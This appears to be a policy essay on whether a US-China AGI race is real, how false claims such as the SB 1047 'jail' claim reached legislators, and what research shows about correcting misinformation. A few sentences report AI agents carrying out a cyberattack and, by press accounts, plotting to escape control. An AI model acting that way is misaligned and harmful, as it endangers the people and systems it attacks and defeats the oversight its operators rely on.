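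He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for it. The government was concentrating on getting businesses to use AI, hoping this would make the economy less dependent on cheap exports.

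China's published plans mostly fit this account. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer. The older AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, as a serious state effort would probably require. The Transformer article's writer wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's interpretation, but anyone can check the wording of the plans. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* cites a Chinese expert who said that AGI was not driving Communist Party policy.

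Claims of a secret Chinese programme have circulated for years. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the case for racing does not depend on China racing now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that advocates of racing assume only that some other actor is racing or is likely to do so. Chinese leaders could change their minds, and a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have already said they want to build AGI. In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Communist Party would recognise AGI's importance, and argued that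 the United States should build a large enough lead that it could give up part of it to work on safety.

The small gap in capability makes a late start by China plausible. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, says the usual estimate was once that China was about seven months behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the Chinese models released around Lunar New Year within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. However, test scores may understate the gap. Mahmood also accuses Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. A developer that depends on copying will find it easier to follow closely than to overtake, and would have less to copy if the leader slowed down.

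The same closeness weakens Aschenbrenner's plan. The race model supports his claim that a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, but a lead of a few months may leave little time for them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also object, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that the plan assumes that China would not start a war to prevent an American superintelligence and that the United States would use its lead for safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, arriving first may not matter so much, since Chinese laboratories could probably follow soon afterwards, as other countries did with the atomic bomb.

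Ó hÉigeartaigh presents strong evidence against the claim that China's government is already committed to a race to superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence that China won't join one, and that question remains unsettled. "Fiction" is also too strong a word for the rivalry as a whole. He and Loke accept that the two countries will compete over AI, and the countries' companies clearly do.

People who believe in an AI race with China disagree about what it requires. At an event in September 2025, Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, wanted American technology to spread around the world. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, at the same event, put beating China ahead of regulation. Each position suits the speaker's business or politics, so the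 race is a convenient argument for quite different policies. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

Rendall and colleagues worry most about how far officials might go to avoid losing. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the race model, accepting that much risk corresponds to a value of e close to 1. Only a very bleak view of the rival would justify such a value, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence suggests that some Americans hold that view without knowing much about what China is doing.

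Mistaken American beliefs about China's intentions could also become self-fulfilling. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes how American beliefs could change China's intentions.

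## How false claims reach and influence policymakers

The White House opened its AI Action Plan by stating that America is in a race for AI dominance, but most beliefs that guide officials are harder to trace. An official who hears a false claim may act on it, ignore it, or repeat it to justify a decision already made, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### A test for influence

It is reasonable to conclude that a false claim influenced a decision if the official heard or read the claim, believed it, cited it as a reason, and would have acted differently without it. Suppose a senator hears that a bill would cost $10 billion when the true figure is $1 billion. She believes the larger figure, quotes it in a speech and votes against the bill. If she had promised a month earlier to oppose the bill whatever it cost, the false figure did not change her vote, although it did change what she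 said in her speech.

Whether a false claim changed an official's decision matters most and is hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what the official would have done without it. Earlier votes, staff memos and the order of events can provide evidence. Whether the official cited the claim is easiest to check, but officials can act on a claim without citing it, or cite one they don't believe.

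### How claims reach officials

Officials rarely study AI systems themselves. In a letter to the speaker of the California State Assembly, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo (2024) wrote that they had based their position "in no small part" on consultations with the staff of the US House science committee. Lofgren was the committee's senior Democrat, and Eshoo was a former member. The committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. Its staff, mostly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts, talked constantly with academics, companies, venture capitalists, open-source developers and federal agencies.

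Good staff can introduce errors as well as filter them out. A footnote in the same letter says that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report that found "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The analysis it cites, by Schaeffer and colleagues, examined why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They argued that this is often because a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, and that with partial credit the improvement looks gradual. This does not show that models lack the abilities. The "sparks" phrase comes from a separate Microsoft paper about GPT-4. The footnote therefore misreports the study and makes AI seem less capable, though nothing suggests that it decided the members' position.

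Lobbyists and trade groups bring claims to officials directly and recruit constituents to do the same. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a website on which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. Some of the constituents who write to officials may not exist. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports an experiment in which Cornell researchers sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators. Legislators replied to messages written by GPT-3, an already outdated language model, almost as often as to those written by people (15.4% versus 17.3%). This doesn't prove that they struggled to tell the two apart, as the headline claims, because an office can answer a message it suspects is fake.

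Officials also cite news reports. Lofgren and Eshoo's letter cited Reuters on criminals' use of AI for sexual blackmail. A California senator who disagreed with them cited Bloomberg on the danger of AI-designed biological weapons. An error in a news report can therefore end up in an official letter, where a footnote makes it look well supported.

Fiction can raise a question that officials then investigate. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war, and asked his top general whether this could happen. The general reported a week later that the problem was worse than Reagan thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The film seems to have prompted the inquiry, but the directive was based on what officials found. President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a hostile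 AI in 2023, before he signed an executive order on AI. One of his aides said the film had given him more to worry about, but work on AI policy was already under way.

People also use fiction to dismiss a danger. In August 2024, the California Assembly passed an AI safety bill about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The bill did not mention killer robots, but a trade group's policy director said it had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world, according to Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*.

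### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

The most direct evidence on how legislators respond to messages about AI comes from Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random. A message contained a story about AI, expert information about AI, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each of these had two versions, one presenting AI as a matter of technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics.

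One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The expert messages came with fact sheets. All the emails invited legislators to an online seminar that December, and the researchers recorded who clicked the links, who registered and who attended.

Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the control message (an invented figure), 12.8% would have responded to expert information and 13.4% to a story. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories were as effective as expert information. The ethical framing worked as well as the competitive one. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states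 with less experience of AI policy.

A click is evidence of interest, but it does not show that the legislator believed the message, or even that the legislator rather than an assistant opened it. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), an article for a general audience, describes narratives as "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but the experiment did not measure persuasion. It did not test false claims either, since Williams's arrest really happened. The results suggest that a false story could get attention as easily as a true fact sheet, but a legislator who attends a seminar might learn there that the story is wrong.

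Getting a policymaker's attention may be much easier than changing their position. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators information about real bills on veterans or higher education. In each experiment, the researchers found no significant effect on whether legislators cosponsored the bills or supported them on Twitter.

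In the first experiment, a legislative staff member gave the same briefings as a citizen advocate for veterans. The advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, so nearly all of them heard the information, but they were no more likely to cosponsor the bills. The staff member's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. That is plausible, but only one person filled each role, so the difference could also be due to the individuals. The fourth experiment provides little evidence because no legislator in either group posted the requested message.

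None of these bills concerned AI, and findings about a lobbyist with accurate information about student aid may not apply to an industry campaign with alarming claims. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that legislators do what lobbyists tell them. They also suggest that a false claim could do more harm if a trusted staff member believed it first.

### SB 1047 and the jail claim

The best documented case of a false claim about AI regulation concerns California's Senate Bill 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to reduce the risk of catastrophes, such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused more than $500 million in damage. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and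 follow a safety plan, test their models for dangerous abilities, and be able to shut them down. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

The bill also required developers to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. According to the text quoted by Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the certification had to describe the "nature and magnitude of critical harms" that a model might reasonably cause. It also had to assess the risk that the developer's safety plan would fail to prevent them.

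The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill. More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter claimed that, because of the perjury clause, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

On 1 July, Wiener called this "categorically false" and a scare tactic in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). A person commits perjury only by stating under oath something they know to be untrue. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about what a model will do.

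Three hypothetical developers illustrate the difference between perjury and a failure to anticipate misuse. The first tests a model, honestly concludes that it could not help anyone attack a power grid, and certifies this. A criminal then uses the model to attack a power grid. The developer failed to anticipate misuse but did not commit perjury, because it did not lie. The second developer commits perjury by certifying that its model can't help with such an attack after its tests show that it can. The third gets ambiguous results, privately thinks the danger is considerable, and describes it as low. A prosecutor might try to prove that this developer lied, but that would be difficult.

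Andreessen Horowitz's reply of 2 August focused on cases like the third. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, accepted that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". He objected that company officers would have to swear to imprecise judgements about risk and might fear prosecution if they left out some unlikely disaster. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certifications less informative. This is a reasonable objection to using perjury for predictions, but it does not support Y Combinator's claim, because an officer who overlooks a danger has not knowingly sworn to anything false.

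a16z had previously put the point more carefully in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, which warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the agency could land a developer in jail. That is fair if the misrepresentation is deliberate. Other opponents kept to the broader version. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* described a hypothetical attacker who uses a model to write a convincing email, and suggested that the developer might be investigated for perjury. A misguided investigation is possible, but the developer in this example makes no false statement for a prosecutor to investigate.

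A claim counts as false only if a checkable record contradicts it. The jail claim meets that standard because it contradicted the bill's text and California's definition of perjury, both of which were public. The letter's writers may have misread the clause, so the false claim doesn't show that Y Combinator meant to deceive anyone.

### Which other objections were false

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary broadly sympathetic to the bill, identifies three more claims as actual or possible misrepresentations. One was that developers would have to guarantee that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. This was also false, because the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

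The dispute over the "kill switch" was less clear. Critics including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can no longer turn it off. Wiener replied that the requirement covered only models in the developer's control. An amendment of 20 June had set this limit for copies and modified versions, but the text still applied the requirement to "a covered model" without it. Andreessen Horowitz pointed this out, and Brookings agrees that the wording could have caused confusion. Wiener's claim that he had made the matter "crystal clear" was therefore wrong at the time, although the final amendments added the missing words.

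Both sides also overstated their case about the bill's effect on start-ups. Wiener wrote that it did not apply to them. That was true of nearly all start-ups, but Andreessen Horowitz noted that several it had funded had raised well over $100 million to train models, and a start-up that spent that much on one model could be covered. The firm, in turn, exaggerated the bill's reach by using the wrong threshold. It counted "at least three existing models" above 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a sign of how many developers the bill would soon reach, but that threshold was for models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing covered model further. The three models, including GPT-4, were not made that way, so their threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached.

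Andreessen Horowitz expected more start-ups to come under the bill as computing power grew. But as computing gets cheaper, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would eventually cost less than the bill's $100 million threshold, and the bill would no longer cover such a model.

| Objection | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | False |
| Developers would have to guarantee that every use is safe | False |
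| The shutdown rule would reach open-source models | Arguable until the August amendments |
| Developers would stop releasing open-source models for fear of liability | Forecast, never tested |
| AI companies would leave California | Forecast, never tested |
| Safety tests were too immature to base a law on | Reasonable disagreement |
| The law should regulate uses of AI instead of models | Reasonable disagreement |

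Many critics of the bill did not use the false claims. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports objections from two critics that better information about the perjury clause would not have answered. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face supported the aim of making developers more accountable but worried that the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities or groups of researchers. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, said he had read every version and found the standards frustratingly vague.

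### The letters from Congress

Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August. Her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), does not mention jail. She argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, and that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they could be held liable for what other people did with them.

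Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), pointing out that the federal standards institute had just issued detailed draft guidance. He added that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass a law. Both letters were partly right, because the guidance existed, but only as a draft. Officials can understand the facts perfectly and still disagree about how good a test has to be before the law can require it, because that is a question of judgement.

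On 15 August 2024, a group of California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They said it would create unnecessary risks for the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit", as quoted in GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, called some of the members' claims "outright false". But the quoted claim is mainly a forecast about costs and benefits, which no document could have refuted at the time.

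### From the amendments to the veto

An Assembly committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August, subject to substantial amendments. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments removed the penalty of perjury, and developers would instead submit "statements of compliance" to the state's attorney general. Companies would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", an older legal standard that is familiar to courts but probably less demanding.

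Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged on 19 August that the bill had improved but still opposed it. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom of California objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models outside its scope might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This part of his argument was almost the opposite of the industry campaign's complaint that the bill would burden small developers. His premise about small models was a forecast and not a false claim.

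### Whether the jail claim changed the outcome

Newsom may well have heard the jail claim, which was prominent in the debate, but that is weak evidence that it influenced him. There is no evidence that he believed it. The bill that reached his desk no longer contained the perjury clause, so the claim did not describe that bill even on Y Combinator's reading. His argument about thresholds also does not depend on the claim.

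It is hard to know what Governor Newsom would have done about SB 1047 without the claim that it could send developers to jail. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, the narrower safety law that Anthropic had backed. SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers, so a computing threshold alone was evidently not enough to make him reject a law. His decisions could be explained without the jail claim. Perhaps he had other reasons for the veto, such as the cost to industry or the opposition of prominent Democrats, or perhaps he accepted the threshold in SB 53 because that law requires less of companies.

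The claim is more likely to have influenced the amendments. Wiener replied to it and removed the clause it attacked about six weeks later. But he plainly did not believe it, so the case fails the test's second condition. An official can give way to a false claim without believing it if enough other people do. In a case like this, the test has to cover whether other people believed the claim and whether their belief put pressure on the official.

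Brookings says that Wiener's side changed the bill to accommodate opposition that some of the misconceptions had created. This is plausible, though the commentary cites no memo or interview. There were also good reasons to drop the perjury clause. Some people worried that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse it, and since California rarely convicts anyone of perjury, the bill lost little by removing it. Without a record of the negotiations, outsiders can't tell how much the false claim influenced the change and how much these legitimate concerns did.

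The less famous claim, about guaranteeing safety, may have mattered more. Brookings thinks it "likely played a role" in the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, which could have weakened developers' precautions if the bill had become law. Anthropic requested the change that Brookings considers most significant, which stopped the attorney general from suing over negligence before any harm was imminent or had occurred. Brookings does not attribute this request for a different policy to a misunderstanding.

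False claims could also have affected the outcome by reducing legislators' support for the bill. Senate votes against it rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the amendments had weakened it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, and the bill's 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly were six short of that. However, nobody has shown that a false claim changed any of these votes, and California's legislature almost never overrides a veto.

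The jail claim was false and spread widely, and it probably added to the pressure for one amendment. The evidence does not show that it caused the veto.

### When exaggerated danger misdirects policy

Policymakers can also make mistakes by overestimating a danger. In a 2023 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matt O'Shaughnessy argued that hype about superintelligence could misdirect policy. Legislators have limited time, and if they spend a month on hearings about a machine that may never exist, they can't spend that month on biased hiring software or fraud. Misunderstanding the danger can also lead them to write the wrong rule. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies might make sense if the main threat were a single superintelligent system, but it would be a serious mistake if most of the harm came from careless use of ordinary systems.

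Lofgren made a newer version of this argument in her letter about SB 1047. She wrote that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. She found little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

Wiener replied that the bill was not about existential risk. Its text supports him, since the harms it covered included a cyberattack costing $500 million, which would be a disaster but would not come close to ending humanity. He also denied that the bill displaced work on present harms. California's legislature had started the session with more than 50 bills on AI, about 30 of which were still pending, and he listed nine on subjects such as deepfakes, political adverts and automated decisions. Newsom signed several bills on AI in elections and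 entertainment that September, before he vetoed SB 1047.

This is good evidence that one state could work on both kinds of harm at once. SB 1047 may still have taken attention from the other bills, and Congress, which passes far fewer laws, may have less room to do both. The evidence also does not address the concern that fear leads to badly designed rules. To support that concern, a critic would have to identify a rule that officials adopted because of an exaggerated claim. SB 1047 is a poor example because the governor vetoed it and the size of the risks it addressed was unsettled.

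Lofgren's division of risks into hypothetical and demonstrable ones can also go out of date. Since the Hugging Face breach, a cyberattack by AI agents is no longer hypothetical. This does not mean she misread the evidence available in 2024, but an official who repeated her argument unchanged in 2026 would be relying on outdated evidence.

Supporters of the bill also made forecasts. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly. A claim that threats "might" emerge is impossible to refute, and a governor can't use it to judge how much caution the danger justifies.

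### The "hoax" remark of 2026

In autumn 2026 President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". The word implies both that AI will not take over, which is an unsettled forecast, and that the people who warn about it are deliberately deceiving the public, which would make their warnings disinformation. As with the charge that companies use fear as marketing, the claim of deception would need evidence that the people giving the warnings privately believe something else.

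House Speaker Mike Johnson offered an interpretation of the remark, but an ally's interpretation is poor evidence of what a president believes. Trump may have thought the danger was invented, or real but exaggerated, or he may have wanted to reassure voters and investors. Someone trying to correct him would need to respond differently in each case.

The order of events suggests that the "hoax" belief did not create Trump's policy. He had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and his administration had published the AI Action Plan, more than a year before the remark. He could have held the belief privately all along, so the dates do not prove it had no influence. But competition with China and a general dislike of regulation would be enough to explain the policy.

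Other politicians treated the danger as urgent. That September, the Los Angeles Times described Democratic leaders as panicking and Republicans as divided. Its story also said that OpenAI's agents had "secretly plotted" to escape, which overstated what investigators found. If a lawmaker read this, believed it and quoted it in support of a bill, the case would meet the first three conditions of the test. It would probably fail the fourth, because the accurate account of the breach was already a strong reason to act. The exaggeration would matter more if it led the lawmaker to choose the wrong remedy.

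Axios reported on 24 October that AI executives' warnings were irritating officials. Officials can accept that a danger is real and still resent hearing about it from the people building the technology. But their irritation fits the finding by Camp and colleagues that legislators can be unmoved by information from an interested party and respond to the same information from a member of staff. If that holds for AI, an accurate warning from an executive could have little effect until government scientists or independent evaluators confirm it.

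## Methods of preventing and correcting false beliefs

Even a correction from a trusted source can fail, because people may keep relying on a claim after accepting that it is false. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum bases much of his advice on this difficulty, arguing that errors are so hard to remove that it is usually better to stop them from spreading. Research published since 2018 suggests that corrections work better than he thought, while most of his preventive measures remain almost untested.

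### Why correction is hard

In a standard experiment, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions volatile chemicals in a storeroom. One group then reads a correction saying that the storeroom was empty, and another does not. Finally, as *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes, everyone recalls the story and answers questions about what caused the fire. Baum reports that people who had read the correction could repeat it accurately and still blame the chemicals. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

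People can keep relying on a false claim after it has been corrected, partly because the correction doesn't erase the claim from memory. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, people either fail to work the correction into their understanding of the event or fail to recall it when they need it. A correction can also leave an event unexplained. If people are told that chemicals caused a fire and later that there were no chemicals, they no longer have a cause for the fire. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants relied less on the original cause if the correction supplied a different one, such as arson.

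Misinformation may have only a small average effect on people's beliefs after it has been corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence of r = −.05. The statistic r measures how strongly two things are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 or −1 (perfectly), so this result is barely distinguishable from zero. But the effect varied widely between cases, and corrections worked less well if the false claim came from a credible source, if people had heard it several times, or if the correction came late. All three conditions are common in disputes about AI.

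*Did he or didn't he?* tested in three experiments whether retracted accusations still affected people's impressions of the accused. It found no conclusive evidence that they did.

### A dispute over how well corrections work

*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) challenged an influential meta-analysis by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, which had concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were "on average, not successful". The disagreement is about what to average, as the invented ratings below, from 0 to 100, illustrate.

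| Group | Average belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Never heard the claim | 20 |
| Heard the claim | 60 |
| Heard the claim and then a correction | 35 |

The correction lowered belief by 25 points but left it 15 points higher than among people who had never heard the claim. Both numbers are informative, but the meta-analysis counted reductions like the 25 as positive and remainders like the 15 as negative, then averaged them. Here the average would be +5, which makes a correction that removed most of the damage look almost useless. Simmons (2025), in *[127] Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five lost with the five not lost would suggest that the diet had done nothing.

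Researchers usually report such effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The combined effect in the meta-analysis was d = 0.11. Chan and Albarracín's *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) reports an effect of 0.39 for correction alone, a modest but real improvement. Simmons calculated 0.48 with a different statistical model, and −0.39 for the belief that remained.

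Chan and Albarracín explain that they combined the two effects because only 28% of the experiments measured both. They also found signs that researchers who study corrections leave experiments unpublished when the correction fails. If so, 0.39 is too high, but that would not make the original conclusion correct. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the experiments differed so much.

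The two teams also disagree about how often other researchers misread the meta-analysis. Butler and colleagues estimate that 35% of the papers citing it used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín checked the same 52 papers and counted six, or about 12%.

Laboratory studies may also overstate how well corrections work on real-world claims. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had an average effect of r = .35 across 65 studies. The effect was .48 for claims that researchers had made up and .14 for real-world claims. The lower figure is the better guide to correcting a claim about AI, since people may have reasons to want a real-world claim to be true and may hear it again the next day.

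### Whether corrections backfire

Baum advised against messages that say "X is false," warning that they can strengthen belief in X by making it more familiar. Newer evidence has overturned most of that advice.

The idea that corrections backfire owes much to five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006. In two of them, a correction strengthened the false belief among people inclined to hold it. Nyhan (2021) writes in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that journalists and researchers exaggerated this result and that backfire is extremely rare in practice. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) describes a much larger test in which Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried 52 corrections on 10,100 people and none backfired.

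Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, offer an explanation for the earlier reports of backfire. In an experiment run twice, with 388 and 532 people, they asked participants to rate 21 false claims, corrected the claims for some participants, and asked everyone again three weeks later. No claim backfired more often among people who had read the corrections than among those who had not. Apparent backfire was most common for claims that people rated inconsistently. Someone who rates a claim 3 out of 10 one day and 5 three weeks later may just be unsure, but if a correction came in between, the change looks like backfire.

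*Correcting vaccine misinformation* tested the familiarity problem that worried Baum. One group saw a list of myths labelled as myths, with no facts to replace them. Even this did not reproduce the backfire an earlier study reported. A bare denial is still a poor correction because it gives people little to remember, but fear of making things worse is not a good reason to leave misinformation uncorrected.

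If corrections rarely backfire, something else must explain why false beliefs last for years, and Nyhan points to two causes. The first is that the effect of a correction fades. After President Obama released his birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose at once but had returned to its earlier level by 2012. The second is that corrections don't reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Baum's case for prevention is therefore weaker where it relies on false beliefs being hard to dislodge from memory, but stronger where it relies on people being hard to reach.

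### Educating prominent voices

Baum's first preventive measure is to teach scholars, celebrities and journalists about superintelligence before they speak about it. His model is a series of climate science courses for television weather forecasters. Forecasters know about weather but not necessarily about climate, much as most AI researchers know about narrow systems but not about AGI, yet the public asks forecasters about climate and AI researchers about AGI.

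He cites no evidence that the courses changed what viewers believed. The idea is still plausible, because people are more likely to accept unwelcome facts from a source they trust. Nyhan gives local weather forecasters as an example. Baum advises starting with people who have not made up their minds. Someone who has defended a false claim in public is usually busy and has a position to protect.

### Reputational costs

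Baum suggests that prominent people who will not change their minds should face consequences for making false claims. The best evidence is an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, published in 2015 as *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*. During the 2012 election campaign, they studied 1,169 state legislators in nine states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local branch. They sent a randomly chosen third a series of letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputation and lose them votes. The others received either a neutral letter or nothing.

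About 1% of the warned legislators later received a negative rating or had their accuracy questioned in public, compared with just under 3% of the others. This is a relative reduction of about 60%, but it depends on roughly 25 cases. Baum writes that the warned legislators were less likely to make false statements, but the experiment counted only statements that somebody challenged, and nobody checks most of what state legislators say. The letters may have made the legislators more accurate, or may just have led them to say less.

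Baum's other example is less encouraging than he suggests. Betsy McCaughey, a writer and politician, won a National Magazine Award in the 1990s for an article containing a false claim about President Clinton's health plan. When she helped start the "death panels" story in 2009, critics attacked her heavily. Baum thinks this probably reduced the story's spread, but it still spread widely. According to Nyhan, Congress dropped the provision the story was about, which would have paid for voluntary conversations about end-of-life care. He writes that the government did not introduce such payments until 2015.

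Shaming people over claims about AI has further risks. Baum tentatively suggests the slogan "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI" but acknowledges that criticism can end a useful relationship. A developer who feels insulted may stop listening to advice on safety. The critic may seem to want to restrict free speech, and a professional contrarian may enjoy the attention. Shaming is even harder to justify when a claim is unsettled, because the person may turn out to be right. If researchers expect ridicule for an unusually high or low estimate of the danger, they may give a conventional one, and surveys of experts will then show more agreement than there is. Critics should therefore shame people only for claims that a record contradicts, and shaming works best if the person can end it by issuing a correction.

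### Pressure on institutions and the media

Companies also have reputations to protect. Baum notes that a polluter can use green advertising to improve its image while correctly telling the public that global warming is real. He suggests that companies could likewise provide accurate statements about superintelligence if the public wanted them. This seems optimistic, since a company can choose the accurate statements that help it.

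His other suggestion is pressure from employees. Google's employees persuaded it to leave Project Maven, a military AI programme, in 2018, and OpenAI's president withdrew a $25 million donation in 2026 after staff objected. Neither protest was about a false claim, but both show that employees can change what a company or its leaders do, so it is reasonable to think they could also stop a misleading campaign.

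Baum recommends that journalists hold debates on questions that are still open. A programme about climate change could still have two sides and some drama if guests argued over carbon taxes instead of whether the planet is warming. A programme about AI could discuss what governments should regulate, and take it as given that companies are trying to build AGI. Nyhan adds that reports should feature nonpartisan experts more prominently than politicians, because party labels encourage people to pick a side.

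Few researchers have tested measures like these in real newsrooms or companies, so much of the support for them is expert opinion. Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) surveyed 150 academics who study misinformation for *A survey of expert views on misinformation*. The most popular remedy was changing the design of social media platforms, which 89% favoured. Among measures aimed at individuals, 72% thought digital and media literacy training would be effective if widely adopted, and 58% said the same of inoculation, the least popular option.

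### Legal duties

Baum doubted that the law could do much. He cited *United States v. Philip Morris*, in which a court found that tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking. The case began in 1999, after decades of deception. The court ruled in 2006, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2009. Baum thought that AI would change too quickly for such cases, and that courts could not establish the truth about a technology that did not yet exist.

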